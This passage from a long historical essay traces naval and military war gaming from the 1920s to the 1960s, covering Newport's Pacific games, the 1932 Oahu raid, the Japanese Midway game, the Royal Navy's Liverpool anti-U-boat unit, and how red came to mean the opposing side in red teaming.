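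The game of 1933 had the greatest effect. Orange, the Japanese side, made two mass night torpedo attacks, and most of the American battleships suffered underwater damage. Friedman says that Blue, the American side, had won, as usual, through greater numbers, whereas Vlahos stresses that the Japanese battle line was still fresh and waiting. The college's evaluator, Captain Van Auken, saw that the victory would not last. The damaged ships would stay afloat only while their pumps ran, and the southern Philippines had no dry dock where they could be repaired, while the Japanese could go home for repairs. Manila had also fallen before the fleet could arrive, and an army officer remarked afterwards that the army had always known it would.

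The Chief of Naval Operations received Van Auken's account and, according to Friedman, changed the war plan to a step-by-step advance from one island base to the next. By 1935 the Blue players were advancing through the Japanese-held islands and building a base at Truk, in the Carolines. Friedman argues that without the 1933 game, the Marines might never have developed the landing craft and methods they used in the Second World War.

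That claim goes too far, because Vlahos's appendix lists a game for the class of 1929 whose first phase concerned bases for the Pacific advance. In another of the class's games, four divisions landed on Luzon, with 470 supply ships and 137 oilers to keep the fleet in action. Students had therefore thought about bases and landings years before 1933. The difference in 1933 was that somebody put the case against the old plan in writing and the head of the navy read it, which is a clearer path from a game to a decision than most red teams in this history had.

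The games taught less about how to end the war. No game of the period included an invasion of Japan, and players expected to win by blockade. In a December 1933 discussion, some players questioned whether a blockade would be enough and pointed out that Japan feared air attacks on its cities. Friedman admits that nobody gamed a large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, which became an important part of the real war. He suggests that the players were too used to imagining powerful neutrals, above all Britain, whose trade such a campaign would have disrupted.

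### Who developed carrier tactics

Friedman also credits the games with much of the navy's skill with aircraft carriers. Games could include planes that did not exist yet, and they let officers who had never flown command them. Players lost so many aircraft that the navy prepared to train pilots in large numbers. They often lost the use of a carrier's flight deck too, so the navy looked for decks that a crew could repair at sea. One student, Roscoe MacFall, devised a circular formation for the fleet, and another, Chester Nimitz, later persuaded the fleet to adopt it.

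The college also advised the navy on ship design. When the navy asked how it should use carriers, the college's president replied with percentages from the 1930 games, and Friedman says the answer helped shape the next class of carriers. Jon Scott Logel, a historian at the college, adds in the same Hoover discussion that Captain Harris Laning told the navy's General Board in 1924 how carriers had performed in the 1922 games.

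But a game could not show whether a crew could land, refuel and relaunch dozens of planes on a moving deck. Captain Joseph Reeves worked that out aboard the *Langley*, the navy's first carrier, which was experimental. He changed how the crew arranged planes on deck and increased the pace of flying, although some experienced aviators thought it dangerous. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* says that his methods became the basis of all American carrier operations and credits naval aviators with much of the navy's progress. This is the best argument that the fleet, not the college, developed carrier tactics.

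The aviators tested their methods in the Fleet Problems, large live exercises that the navy held from 1923 to 1940. Umpires decided which ships had "sunk" and which planes had "crashed". In January 1929, Fleet Problem IX brought together about two-thirds of the navy's carriers and nearly three-quarters of its battleships. The Blue force defended the Panama Canal, and the Black force, under Admiral William Pratt, had to disable it.

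Pratt planned to approach by way of the Galapagos Islands, but the exercise budget did not cover enough fuel for his destroyers to take that route. Reeves, by then a rear admiral, proposed sending the new carrier *Saratoga* with a single cruiser. Before dawn on 26 January, the *Saratoga* began launching 70 planes from 140 miles out. They reached the canal at about seven o'clock and surprised the defenders. The umpires ruled that the planes had destroyed two sets of locks and closed the canal. No planes were lost to enemy action, though several ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender".

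Blue battleships then found the *Saratoga* in a foggy area, and she was ruled sunk. A submarine fired torpedoes at her a little later, and the umpires ruled her sunk again but kept her in the exercise. The day before, her sister ship, the *Lexington*, had come under fire from battleships. She should have been ruled lost, but the umpires wanted her to continue, so they ruled her damaged and cut her speed to 18 knots. Such rulings made sense in an expensive exercise that happened once a year, but they also let officers see what carriers might achieve without facing the full consequences of losing them.

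The admirals disagreed about the result. Henry Wiley, who commanded the fleet, worried about the danger to the carriers, while Pratt thought closing the canal was worth losing a carrier. After the 1931 manoeuvres, according to the newspaper report *Air Attacks*, Pratt said that most officers now thought air attack less useful against a fleet than they had expected. Reeves agreed that planes alone could not stop battleships.

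Reeves had studied at Newport before he commanded the *Langley*, and Friedman says Reeves's method solved a problem the games had revealed, so it is hard to separate the college's contribution from the fleet's. Most likely, the college showed officers why they needed many planes in the air at once, and the fleet found out how to put them there. The college has its strongest claim to influence over people who never worked on a flight deck, such as Raymond Spruance, a cruiser officer who went on to command carriers at Midway. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman notes that British students of the 1930s heard just one lecture on naval aviation.

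The college lost much of its influence after 1933. The navy moved it into the school system the following year and stopped asking for its views on new ships. Friedman could not find out why.

### The raid on Oahu, February 1932

At dawn on Sunday, 7 February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell sent about 150 planes from the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington* on a mock attack against Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. Japanese carriers attacked the same island on a Sunday morning nearly ten years later, and writers have retold Yarnell's raid ever since, many of them inaccurately.

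The raid was part of Grand Joint Exercise No. 4, in which the army and navy practised recapturing Hawaii from an occupying enemy. The Joint Board, which coordinated the two services, had drawn up the problem by April 1931, according to the U.S. Navy's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931). Fleet Problem XIII was a separate exercise, though the two are often confused. Even the Army War College's journal, War Room (2024), treats them as simultaneous. The Naval War College Archives' *Memorandum, Umpire reports* (1932) lists both by name, and Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, dates the start of the Fleet Problem to March.

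Yarnell's own report, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), lists about fifteen enemy submarines and a small mine squadron, but no battleships. The popular story that his planes "destroyed" every battleship in the harbour, which We Are The Mighty repeats, therefore cannot be true. His pilots attacked airfields, hangars, anti-aircraft guns and an army barracks. Some of the parked planes they machine-gunned were dummies, and the defenders had already emptied the main ammunition store.

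The umpires ruled that Yarnell had lost 26 of the 139 planes they counted in the raid. They also assessed the *Saratoga* as 19 per cent damaged, because a submarine had fired two torpedoes at her while the planes were away. American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026) puts the losses at 45 planes, but Yarnell's figure of 26 comes from a table he compiled within three weeks. He still had 134 planes fit for service the next morning.

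Three days later, on 10 February, the umpires assessed far heavier losses against Yarnell's force. After a large air battle, they ruled that a bomb had wrecked the *Saratoga*'s flight deck, and that evening they left him with 52 planes, only three of them fighters. The troops who landed on 12 February had little air cover, and *War Room* reports that enemy planes strafed the beaches and "sank" a transport.

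Yarnell thought many of these rulings were wrong. He complained that umpires worked in a hurry from incomplete information, using rules that reacted in "artificial, misleading, or unforeseen ways". He believed that in a real war his raids would have wrecked the main airfields and given him control of the air. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his pilots' attacks on dummies suggest that he may have overrated the damage. But the umpires had no better way to measure the damage, since nobody had yet fought a carrier battle.

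Yarnell concluded that an enemy would most likely base planes on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range, which is surprising given his reputation for predicting the attack on Pearl Harbor. He thought no country would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences when it had other means. The umpires held a similar view. *American Heritage* quotes their final report as doubting that carriers could attack a well-defended Oahu without heavy losses, though it presents this as a failure to listen to Yarnell.

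After the exercise, Yarnell asked for more carriers and more light ships to protect them. The commander of the landing force, General Malin Craig, wanted one commander for all troops ashore and control of the air before any landing. His men had come ashore in ordinary ships' launches, which sailors on the beach hauled in with ropes, and the guns and wagons took more than seven hours to land. *War Room* finds Craig's concerns about command and air cover reflected in the army's landing manual of 1944, but names no change to Oahu's air defences resulting from the raid. *American Heritage* says that Japanese observers reported on the raid and that a Japanese staff study of 1936 recommended a surprise air attack if the American fleet lay at Pearl Harbor. It gives no source for either statement and does not show that the raid influenced the study.

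### Nimitz and the kamikaze

After the war Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, praised the college in a famous remark. In the version that Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History Winning a Future War* (2019) quotes from Friedman's book, he said that somebody at the college had at some point experienced everything that happened in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks. Logel says the remark took its familiar form only in 1962, after the college and the retired admiral exchanged letters, and calls it a "myth".

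Taken literally, the remark is false. Nobody had gamed the submarine campaign against Japanese shipping on anything like its real scale, and the players did not know what Japanese torpedoes could do. They also spent much of their time on a major clash of battle lines, which Vlahos counted in 71 tactical games. That clash never came in the form they imagined. But the games had included night torpedo attacks, heavy losses of aircraft, and a long advance through the islands.

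Nimitz's claim is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because players in more than 300 games were bound to encounter most of what could happen in a Pacific war, along with much that never did. An officer in 1941 could not have known which games would prove accurate. The 1933 plan is better evidence of the games' value, because the navy changed it before the war and then fought much as the new plan proposed.

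Logel prefers a remark Nimitz made to the graduating class in early December 1941, days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Nimitz said their training would let them think about a problem in the same way and carry out a common plan while acting independently. He did not claim that anyone had foreseen the war.

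## War games during the Second World War

Before the German army invaded France in May 1940, its staff played the invasion as a war game. The plan sent a feint into Belgium and the Netherlands and most of the tanks through the Ardennes forest, farther south, so its success depended on how soon the French recognized the main attack. Lieutenant Colonel Ulrich Liss, an expert on the western armies, played the French commander, Maurice Gamelin. He reacted slowly to the tanks because he expected Gamelin to do the same. According to Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Liss's slow response led Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, to put the main effort in the Ardennes, although the general who would command it thought the campaign unwinnable. In May the Allies reacted only after the Germans had crossed the river Meuse.

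Unlike the students at Newport, who knew little about Japan when they played it, Liss had studied the country he was imitating. His finding also matched Hitler's existing belief that the French and the British could not act quickly, so Hitler had no reason to object to it. The Japanese navy's games of 1941 and 1942 are a harder test of whether commanders accept a game's findings, because some of the results went against plans that the fleet's commander had already chosen.

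### Japan's games before Pearl Harbor

German officers brought the war game to Japan in the late nineteenth century, as Wong notes. One of them, Jakob Meckel, the critic of the old Prussian rules, taught at the army's staff college in Tokyo in the 1880s. The Japanese army's game therefore has a documented link with Prussia, but the origin of the navy's game is less clear. The navy's staff college also took up gaming, and the navy's leaders credited games with their success against Russia in 1904 and 1905, but the rules for ships must have come from somewhere else. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a hobbyist's series of blog posts, suggests the Royal Navy's rules of 1921 as the source, since Britain and Japan were allies until 1923. This is a guess, because the blogger had not seen the Japanese rules.

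In 1927 Japanese officers gamed an attack on Pearl Harbor by the navy's only two carriers. The simulated attack did little damage, and observers said the decision to attack was rash. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, commander of the Combined Fleet, Japan's main naval force, took up the idea again, and in September 1941 he had a group of chosen officers game it. He wanted to know whether the attack was feasible, whether the fleet could achieve surprise, and which route the carriers should take.

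Participants and commanders disagreed about the games' value. Genda Minoru, the carrier force's air officer, said they "clarified our problem" and that the whole navy worked harder afterwards. Vice Admiral Nagumo Chuichi, the force's designated commander, doubted the success predicted in the games and did not want to risk six carriers at once, but Yamamoto overruled him. After the war another participant, Yoshioka Hansaku, told American interrogators that the games had inflated Japanese strength and that the umpires had favoured the Japanese side. If he was right, the losses those umpires assessed are poor evidence of the attack's likely losses. Wong traces no particular change in the plan to the games, and Yamamoto kept his six carriers, so the clearest effect was on the pace of preparation.

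### Nine hits

In the spring of 1942 Yamamoto planned to seize Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific, and to destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. From 1 to 4 May he hosted a game aboard the battleship *Yamato* for the commanders who would carry out the plan. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and served as chief umpire. The players went on from Midway to New Caledonia and Fiji, then to strikes on Australia, and finally to Hawaii.

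Two Japanese officers, Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, described the best-known incident in the history of war gaming in a 1951 book. In the game, Nagumo's carriers had sent their planes to attack Midway when the American player's bombers arrived from the island. Okumiya, one of the umpires, threw dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, sinking the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so the *Kaga* still sank but the *Akagi* was only slightly damaged. When the players moved on to New Caledonia and Fiji, the *Kaga* was back in the fleet. According to the book, Ugaki also changed the results of air fights, always in Japan's favour.

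A month later, American dive bombers wrecked both ships and two other carriers at the Battle of Midway, and the game looked in hindsight like a warning that an arrogant admiral had overruled. Later accounts simplified the story. Matthew Caffrey, an American professor of war gaming, writes that Ugaki restored both carriers at once. Wong writes that the spared carrier sailed on to New Caledonia, but in the original account it was, oddly, the sunk carrier that did so.

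Curator Rob Doane defends the ruling in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* The planes in the game were level bombers, which drop their bombs from high up in steady flight, and a ship moving at speed can usually get out of the way. B-17s from Midway made almost exactly this attack in the real battle. In *Battle of Midway*, Cox (2017) counts more than 320 bombs that B-17s dropped on Japanese ships, none of which hit. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) agrees with Doane that Ugaki was right to correct a lucky throw, because the game was meant to test what the forces could do.

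The battle cannot show what Ugaki was thinking a month earlier, though. Doane himself gives a less defensible reason for the ruling, that Ugaki did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive. The throw may also not have been unusual. Doane writes that a pair of dice determined the number of hits. If the umpires simply added the dots, ten of the 36 possible throws would give nine or more hits. In that case the table was wrong and should have been corrected before anyone threw.

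There is also a defence for the return of the *Kaga*. According to a reader's comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis*, the historian Alan Zimm argues that the officers could hardly rehearse the New Caledonia operation without the carrier it required. That is a fair reason to put the ship back for a rehearsal, but it also means that losses in one battle, at Midway, could make the rest of the programme impossible. After Japan lost four carriers there, it postponed and then cancelled the South Pacific operations.

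### The question about the American carriers

Ugaki also asked the best question of the four days, which was what Nagumo's force would do if American carriers appeared while its planes were away. Genda boasted in reply that it would brush the enemy aside with an armoured sleeve. The game gave him no reason to worry, because Captain Matsuda Chiaki, who played the American commander, did not bring his carriers out to fight. Genda later told interrogators that Matsuda's play "might have given us the wrong impression of American thinking". By his account, Matsuda had acted as a Japanese officer would, whereas Liss had shown Halder how the French would probably behave.

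The exchange did lead to one precaution. The blog reports that Nagumo received an order to keep half of his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, Cox writes, he broke this order and began rearming his reserve planes for another strike on Midway before he knew that American carriers were near.

In a further round of gaming, which ended on 25 May, the American carriers did come out. The umpires ruled that both of them and one Japanese carrier were lost, and that two more Japanese carriers were damaged. Nobody seems to have softened the result, although losses on that scale would have upset everything planned for the rest of the year. The round also exposed a gap in the air searches that were supposed to find American ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009). The carriers sailed two days later. Rubel thinks the planners should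 at least have searched more widely to the north-east, where the Americans were waiting, but says it was easier for them to ignore the problem than to give up a plan that depended on surprise. Peter Perla, a historian of war games whom Wong quotes, similarly thinks that changing a few dice rolls did little harm compared with "ignoring the questions and issues raised by the play".

### How good the evidence is

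No record of the May game survived the war. Doane says the story of the nine hits rests on one unreliable eyewitness, Fuchida. Fuchida claimed that the Japanese carriers had a strike on deck, minutes from take-off, when the American dive bombers arrived. According to the records, the planes were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the *Missouri*.

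Doane overlooks Okumiya, who threw the dice, according to the book. Okumiya and Fuchida both had first-hand knowledge, but they wrote together and so cannot confirm each other. Both had been staff officers, and they were writing for readers who blamed the wartime leaders. Ugaki had died in August 1945 and could not answer them. Fuchida also had a friend to protect. He calls Genda "my good friend" in *I Led the Air Attack on Pearl Harbor*, and the blog notes that a later historian, Gordon Prange, identified Genda as the officer who gave the careless answer. The dice result was probably altered, since Okumiya would otherwise have had to invent his own part in it, but the claim that Ugaki always favoured Japan is much less certain.

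Contributors to the Naval War College's journal have argued over Fuchida's honesty, but their dispute does not settle what happened with the dice. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, attacked him as a source. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called that attack biased, and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in the dispute, whether Fuchida demanded another strike on Pearl Harbor in 1941, has no bearing on that question.

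Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, gives a different account. He writes that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, with results close to the real ones, and that the umpire ruled the move "impossible" and revived the lost Japanese ships. If he is right, this was a far worse abuse than cutting nine hits to three, because the umpire threw out the ambush itself. But his account is hard to reconcile with Genda's complaint that Matsuda kept his carriers at home.

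The blog post *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* uses the notes in *Shattered Sword*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's history of the battle, to trace a similar story to a 1946 pamphlet. Chihaya Masataka, a former Japanese naval officer, wrote the pamphlet as an angry attack on the navy's whole conduct of the war. He reported the incident second-hand, without saying who had told him or when in the games it happened. Cox praises *Shattered Sword* as the best book on Midway, so he may well have taken the story from there. Although the pamphlet is five years older than Fuchida's book, its account is hearsay, and the version with the dice has better support.

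### The floor in Liverpool

The German submarine force had used games to develop the wolf pack, in which U-boats spread out across a convoy's likely path and gathered to attack once one of them sighted the convoy. In January 1942 the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) on the top floor of its Liverpool headquarters to work out a defence. Gilbert Roberts led the unit. He was a gunnery officer who had taught at the naval tactical school before the navy discharged him for ill health. Most of his staff were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, and some were barely out of their teens.

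They used the floor as a board. Chalk lines marked distances, models stood for merchant ships, escorts and U-boats, and the staff moved them in two-minute steps. Canvas screens with openings like portholes limited what the players could see, as the screens at Newport had. According to Ahoy - Mac's Web Log, there was room for 24 players at a time.

The unit made its most famous discovery by replaying a real battle. *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) describes how Roberts laid out 48 ships in 12 columns to represent convoy HG 76, which had fought off a wolf pack in December 1941. Roberts wondered how a torpedo had sunk the *Annavore* in the middle of the convoy if U-boats fired from outside it, as most officers believed. He telephoned Admiral Max Horton, who had commanded submarines in the First World War. Horton told him that the only way to press home an attack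 was to creep in among the ships.

That evening Roberts stayed behind with two Wrens, Jean Laidlaw and Janet Okell, and placed a U-boat inside the convoy's columns in the game. They tested ways it could have got there, and only one worked. The U-boat had come up at night from behind, where lookouts seldom checked, and on the surface, where it could outrun the convoy. After firing, it would dive and let the ships pass overhead.

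The escorts usually dashed outwards and dropped depth charges more or less at random. Laidlaw and Okell instead kept them around the convoy, and each swept a triangle while listening for the submarine. According to Parkin, they found it at once, and the next morning Admiral Percy Noble, the sceptical commander in Liverpool, watched a demonstration and promised to signal the new tactic to the fleet within 24 hours. Laidlaw had named it Raspberry, meaning a rude noise aimed at Hitler.

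### What Roberts remembered

Nearly all of this comes from memoirs that Roberts wrote in the 1960s, when he was ill and his memory was failing. Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, checked them against naval records and found that the Raspberry manoeuvre took months, not days as the memoirs suggest. In early April 1942, Roberts briefed the retired admiral who had recruited him, and a convoy seems to have first used the manoeuvre in May.

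Raspberry was only partly new. Commander Frederic Walker, who had led the escorts of HG 76, already had a drill called Buttercup, in which his ships turned together towards one side of the convoy at night, looked for the U-boat and forced it to dive. Raspberry covered the whole perimeter and began with ASDIC, the British form of sonar. Carlson calls Raspberry "Buttercup v2.0" and thinks Roberts criticised Walker unfairly.

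Historians also disagree about the discovery itself. Carlson says German documents contradict Roberts's assumption that U-boats fired from inside the convoy and dived afterwards. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, say that the most successful commanders, the "aces", fired from inside, and they cite Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, and a biography of one of the aces. Roberts was probably right about the aces and wrong to assume that other commanders did the same. As the aces died, more and more of the force were novices who lacked the skill to attack this way. Raspberry did not depend on the theory, because the drill in the official convoy instructions had escorts search all round the convoy, which would have been useful wherever the shot came from.

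Other British analysts asked how the U-boats could do better. Two Royal Navy studies proposed that a pack should stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes together into the mass of ships. Lloyd (2021), in *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, tested this tactic in a computer model of two real convoy battles and found that it steeply increased the number of ships sunk per U-boat. Dönitz never tried it, because he wanted his captains to attack individually. The Royal Navy studies are closer to modern red teaming than the replay of HG 76 is, because the analysts looked for a weakness that the enemy had not yet found.

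The unit was later credited with work it had not done. In September 1943 the Germans began using a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Defence Online (2018), reporting on a re-creation of the unit by a British government laboratory, credits the Wrens with the countermeasure, turning aside and slowing down until the propellers were quiet. Civilian engineers in another department devised it, according to Carlson, and the torpedoes still hit nearly two dozen escorts by the end of the war.

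### A school among other causes

Carlson thinks the unit mattered most as a school. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between March 1942 and July 1945. Most escort commanders were reservists or came from allied navies, and few had any formal training in fighting submarines. Peter Gretton, a distinguished escort commander, said the course "made a number of very stupid officers really THINK".

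The course of the campaign does not show how many ships this saved. The Allies sank 42 U-boats in May 1943, and Dönitz withdrew the rest for a time. But since 1942 the Allies had also gained more escorts, better radar, aircraft over parts of the ocean that had lacked them, and a renewed ability to read German naval messages. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the victory to all these improvements together, along with training and tactics. The timing does not isolate the unit's effect either. The unit had been teaching for a year when U-boats sank more than half a million tons of shipping in 20 days in March 1943. The navy cancelled Raspberry in May, the month of the victory, and replaced it with a drill called Banana.

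Carlson bases his praise on the accounts of people who knew the school, which are enough to show that its pupils valued it. Comparing escort groups whose officers had taken the course with similar groups whose officers had not, all with the same radar and air cover, could help show the course's effect.

### The umpire's position

Roberts built his game on the Royal Navy's 1921 rules, which may also have reached Japan. The rules used no dice and required the staff to take back a move if a player made a mistake that could not happen at sea. Changing a result was therefore ordinary practice. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) allows an umpire to correct a gross error, or to revive lost forces so that training can continue, as American umpires did when they refloated ships in 2002. But it requires the umpire to record the original result and the reason for changing it. Without a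 record of the *Yamato* game, nobody can tell whether Ugaki had a technical objection to the nine hits or only disliked them.

Ugaki's position made the doubt worse, because he was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan was being tested, and he was overruling a lieutenant commander. Even if all his decisions were correct, the officers in the room had reason to suspect them.

Roberts was no more independent, since he helped to design the tactics, taught them and judged the games in which officers tried them out. In a famous session Horton, who later took over the Liverpool command, played a submarine against Okell and lost five times in a row. Carlson thinks Roberts fixed the result ("He cheated"). But escorts used the unit's drills at sea week after week, and the navy could change any that worked poorly, whereas Yamamoto's plan was tried at sea only once.

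The people who heard the results also differed in their ability to act on them. Noble commanded the escorts and had not invented their old tactics, so he could order a new tactic without admitting a mistake. Halder had time to move whole divisions. The officers who watched the 25 May game had written the Midway plan or promised to carry it out, and their carriers were due to sail in two days.

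## How red came to mean the enemy

In their war games, students at Newport called the Japanese navy Orange. Americans who run a war game or a security test today usually call the opponent red, whoever it represents, and their own side blue. Writers on red teaming explain these colours in two ways. Some trace them to Prussia, whose soldiers wore blue. Others say that red stood for the flag of the Soviet Union, the main opponent of the United States in the Cold War. The phrase "red team" connects today's security tests with Kriegsspiel only if the colours came from the Prussian game.

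### Prussian uniforms

In *First principles*, a column for computer security executives, Howard (2020) gives the full Prussian explanation, quoting an article that Peter Attia, a physician and popular writer, had published less than four months earlier. According to Attia, blue pieces stood for the Prussian army because most of its soldiers wore blue, red blocks stood for the enemy, and "the name has stuck ever since". Howard cites no Prussian rule book or letter. Majumdar and colleagues assign the colours the same way in their history of AI red teaming.

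The Prussian war game had red and blue blocks, but under its rules both colours represented Prussian troops, even though Prussian infantry wore dark blue. Verdy called the two sides of his free game western and eastern.

Uniforms might explain the blue but not the red. In the wars against Napoleon, French infantry had mostly worn blue, Austrian infantry white and Russian infantry green. Among the great powers, only Britain dressed its infantry in red, and the British had fought beside the Prussians at Waterloo, nine years before the regiments received the game. Players can also tell red and blue apart at a glance, which is reason enough for a designer to choose them.

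The American evidence counts against Attia's more important claim, that the name stuck. The Naval War College had a documented link with Prussia through William Livermore. If players of the Prussian game had learned to call the enemy red, the college's students should have done so too. Instead they used a different colour for each country.

### A colour for each country

The college used the same colours as the war planners in Washington. The US Army and Navy set up a joint board in 1903, which ordered plans for real and possible threats. According to Routledge's summary of its book on these plans, each major country had a colour. Germany was black, Britain red, Japan orange, Mexico green, China yellow and the United States blue.

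StrategyPage's *Uncle Sam's Technicolor War Plans* lists colour names for about thirty places. Parts of the British Empire had shades of red, with crimson for Canada, scarlet for Australia and garnet for New Zealand. The colours served as cover names, so an officer could mention War Plan Indigo in front of outsiders without revealing that he meant the occupation of Iceland.

It is unclear why the planners chose these colours. StrategyPage suggests that Britain was red because mapmakers tinted its territories reddish, but gives no reason for blue. American soldiers had worn blue for much of the nineteenth century, so the colour could have come from their uniforms, as has been suggested for Prussia, but the evidence is no better.

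Red, which stood for Britain, was often the enemy in the college's tactical games, but red did not yet mean an enemy in general. In the fleet's 1929 exercise, the side that attacked the Panama Canal was Black. For the class of 1937, the college invented an opponent with a fleet like Japan's but larger, and called it White. By the second half of 1941, Red had become an ally. In one game from those months, a Blue-Red convoy of 40 American and British ships faced a German force in the North Atlantic. These examples count against the idea that officers got used to fighting Red and kept the word after they stopped fighting Britain.

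### Red on the game floor

The country colours identified the students' opponents, but the ships on the game floor seem to have been only blue or red. In the Naval War College's *Interview with John K. Martin* (1974), Martin, who worked at the college from 1919 to 1964, at first in its drafting room, remembers Japan as orange, Britain as red, Germany as black and the United States as blue. He also names Russia among the countries in the games but gives it no colour. He agrees when his interviewer, Francis McHugh, suggests that the board had only two colours, with American ships always blue and their opponents' ships red.

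On its own this would be weak evidence. McHugh supplied the answer in his question, and Martin was 70 and did not say which of his 45 years at the college he meant. But his answer matches how players chalked the ships' tracks, in blue for the Americans and red for the other side. A Japanese battleship could therefore be called Orange in the orders while its track on the floor was drawn in red. For the critique after the game, the draftsmen copied the tracks as blueprints and black-and-white slides, which would not have shown the two colours.

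If Martin and the chalk are typical, Americans were already using red for blue's opponent before the Cold War began. The U.S. Army used the same colors in live exercises. In Louisiana in September 1941, its Second Army fought as Red against its Third Army as Blue.

### The Soviet Union as purple

Before the Cold War, American planners used pink for Russia and later purple, according to StrategyPage. They changed Brazil's colour from purple to citron to make purple available. StrategyPage guesses that pink was a political joke. If so, somebody must have chosen it after the revolution of 1917, but StrategyPage's list of colours has no dates. The joke would also suggest that the planners associated Russia with red, but picked a paler shade because red already stood for Britain.

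Purple, the Soviet Union, was not always an enemy in the Newport games. In a game for the class of 1934, it fought Japan alongside Blue, the United States. In another, for the class of 1937, it was a potential ally of Blue.

That changed in 1946, according to *Blue versus Purple* (Hal Friedman, 2017), which draws on the college's surviving records. (Hal Friedman is not the Norman Friedman who wrote *Winning a Future War*.) The war with Japan had ended too suddenly for the college to rewrite its course, so the students of 1945–46 went on fighting Orange. From the summer of 1946, their successors fought Purple, the Soviet Union, in the North Pacific. Blue raided or invaded Kamchatka in some games, and Purple raided or invaded the Aleutian Islands in others. The students commanded both sides. Much of the play followed old patterns, with the few aircraft carriers often dropping out early and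 the two fleets then fighting with surface ships.

The change was gradual even then. Later in the same academic year, one game went back to Orange and repeated the American landing on Iwo Jima, while others moved Purple to the Atlantic.

In 1946 the college kept purple as its colour for the Soviet Union, although officers could have argued for red because of the Soviet flag. This is good evidence that red did not begin as the Soviet colour in American war games. It is weaker evidence of which colour the officers associated with the Soviet Union, because they had inherited a list on which red belonged to Britain.

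The Soviet side at Newport was red by 1988, when Rosenberg published *Being “Red”*. He calls the opponent "Orange" when he writes about the years between the wars, and says that in the 1950s the navy had no real opponent at sea to cast in the "Orange" role. But he uses "Red" and "Blue" for the sides in the older kind of game that the college played before 1976, when a permanent team of intelligence specialists arrived to play the Soviets. The change at Newport therefore came after 1946 and probably before 1976. Rosenberg gives no date, and he may have applied the label of his own day to earlier games.

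### Red at the Pentagon and in NATO

The Pentagon was using red for the enemy side by September 1964, when it played Sigma II-64, a crisis game about Vietnam. The Red Team in the Sigma games could contain smaller teams with their own colours: yellow for China, brown for North Vietnam, black for the Viet Cong and green for the Soviet Union.

This rules out the simplest version of the flag explanation, that red was just the Soviet Union's colour. Red could still have stood for communism, because everyone on that team was both a communist and an enemy of the United States. A game from the same years against a non-communist opponent would be a better test. If the Pentagon also called that side red, the word already meant any opponent. The Newport floor offers a similar test from before the war, since Japan was fiercely anti-communist and its ships were probably red.

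Other American games gave red a narrower meaning. In one about a Soviet attack on Iran, Red was simply the Soviet Union.

Some analysts used the colours without any enemy in mind. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1966) on the validity of war game analysis uses game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, to describe an air campaign between Red and Blue. Both sides try to destroy targets, and on every move each can divide its aircraft among three missions, including air defence and attacks on the other side's air force. Nothing in the description makes Red the aggressor or Blue the home side.

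So an American officer in the mid-1960s could have seen red used for the Soviet Union, for a whole group of communist enemies, or for one of two interchangeable players. That makes it hard to name a year in which American practice settled on red for the enemy. NATO had not settled on it even in the 1980s, at least for naming sides in its exercises. In Able Archer 83, a November 1983 command exercise that ended with a simulated nuclear release, NATO was Blue and its imagined eastern opponent was Orange.

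### The first red teams

Games had a red side before the phrase "red team" existed. Zenko dates the phrase to the early 1960s. The three examples usually given are simulations at RAND, a contract review by the Secretary of Defense, and a study of arms control.

RAND's simulations for the US military had a red team for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. They are the best evidence that the colour came from the Soviet flag, but they do not show that anyone at RAND chose red for that reason. Blue had been the American colour for decades, and red and blue were a familiar pair before RAND existed. RAND was running political games in the 1950s, so if its players already spoke of a red team, the phrase is older than Zenko's date.

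Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, is supposed to have set up a red team and a blue team to explore which company should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. This was probably the TFX ("Tactical Fighter, Experimental"), later the F-111. McNamara gave the contract to General Dynamics in 1962, although the military's selection board had preferred Boeing. A Senate committee investigated the decision the following year.

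Both bidders were American companies, so McNamara's red team can hardly have stood for the Soviet Union. Perhaps each team argued for one company, which would make the exercise an ordinary debate between teams named after colours. Or perhaps the blue team defended a proposed choice and the red team attacked it, which would be red teaming in today's sense. If the story is right, officials were by then using red and blue for the two sides of an argument, even when neither side represented an enemy.

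The arms control study modelled the negotiation of a treaty and then examined how well the treaty would work. Such an exercise needs somebody to bargain for the other side and look for ways to cheat. In the early 1960s the other side would almost certainly have been the Soviet Union. Of the three examples, this one is probably closest to modern red teaming, because the red team would have been testing the treaty as well as playing the other side.

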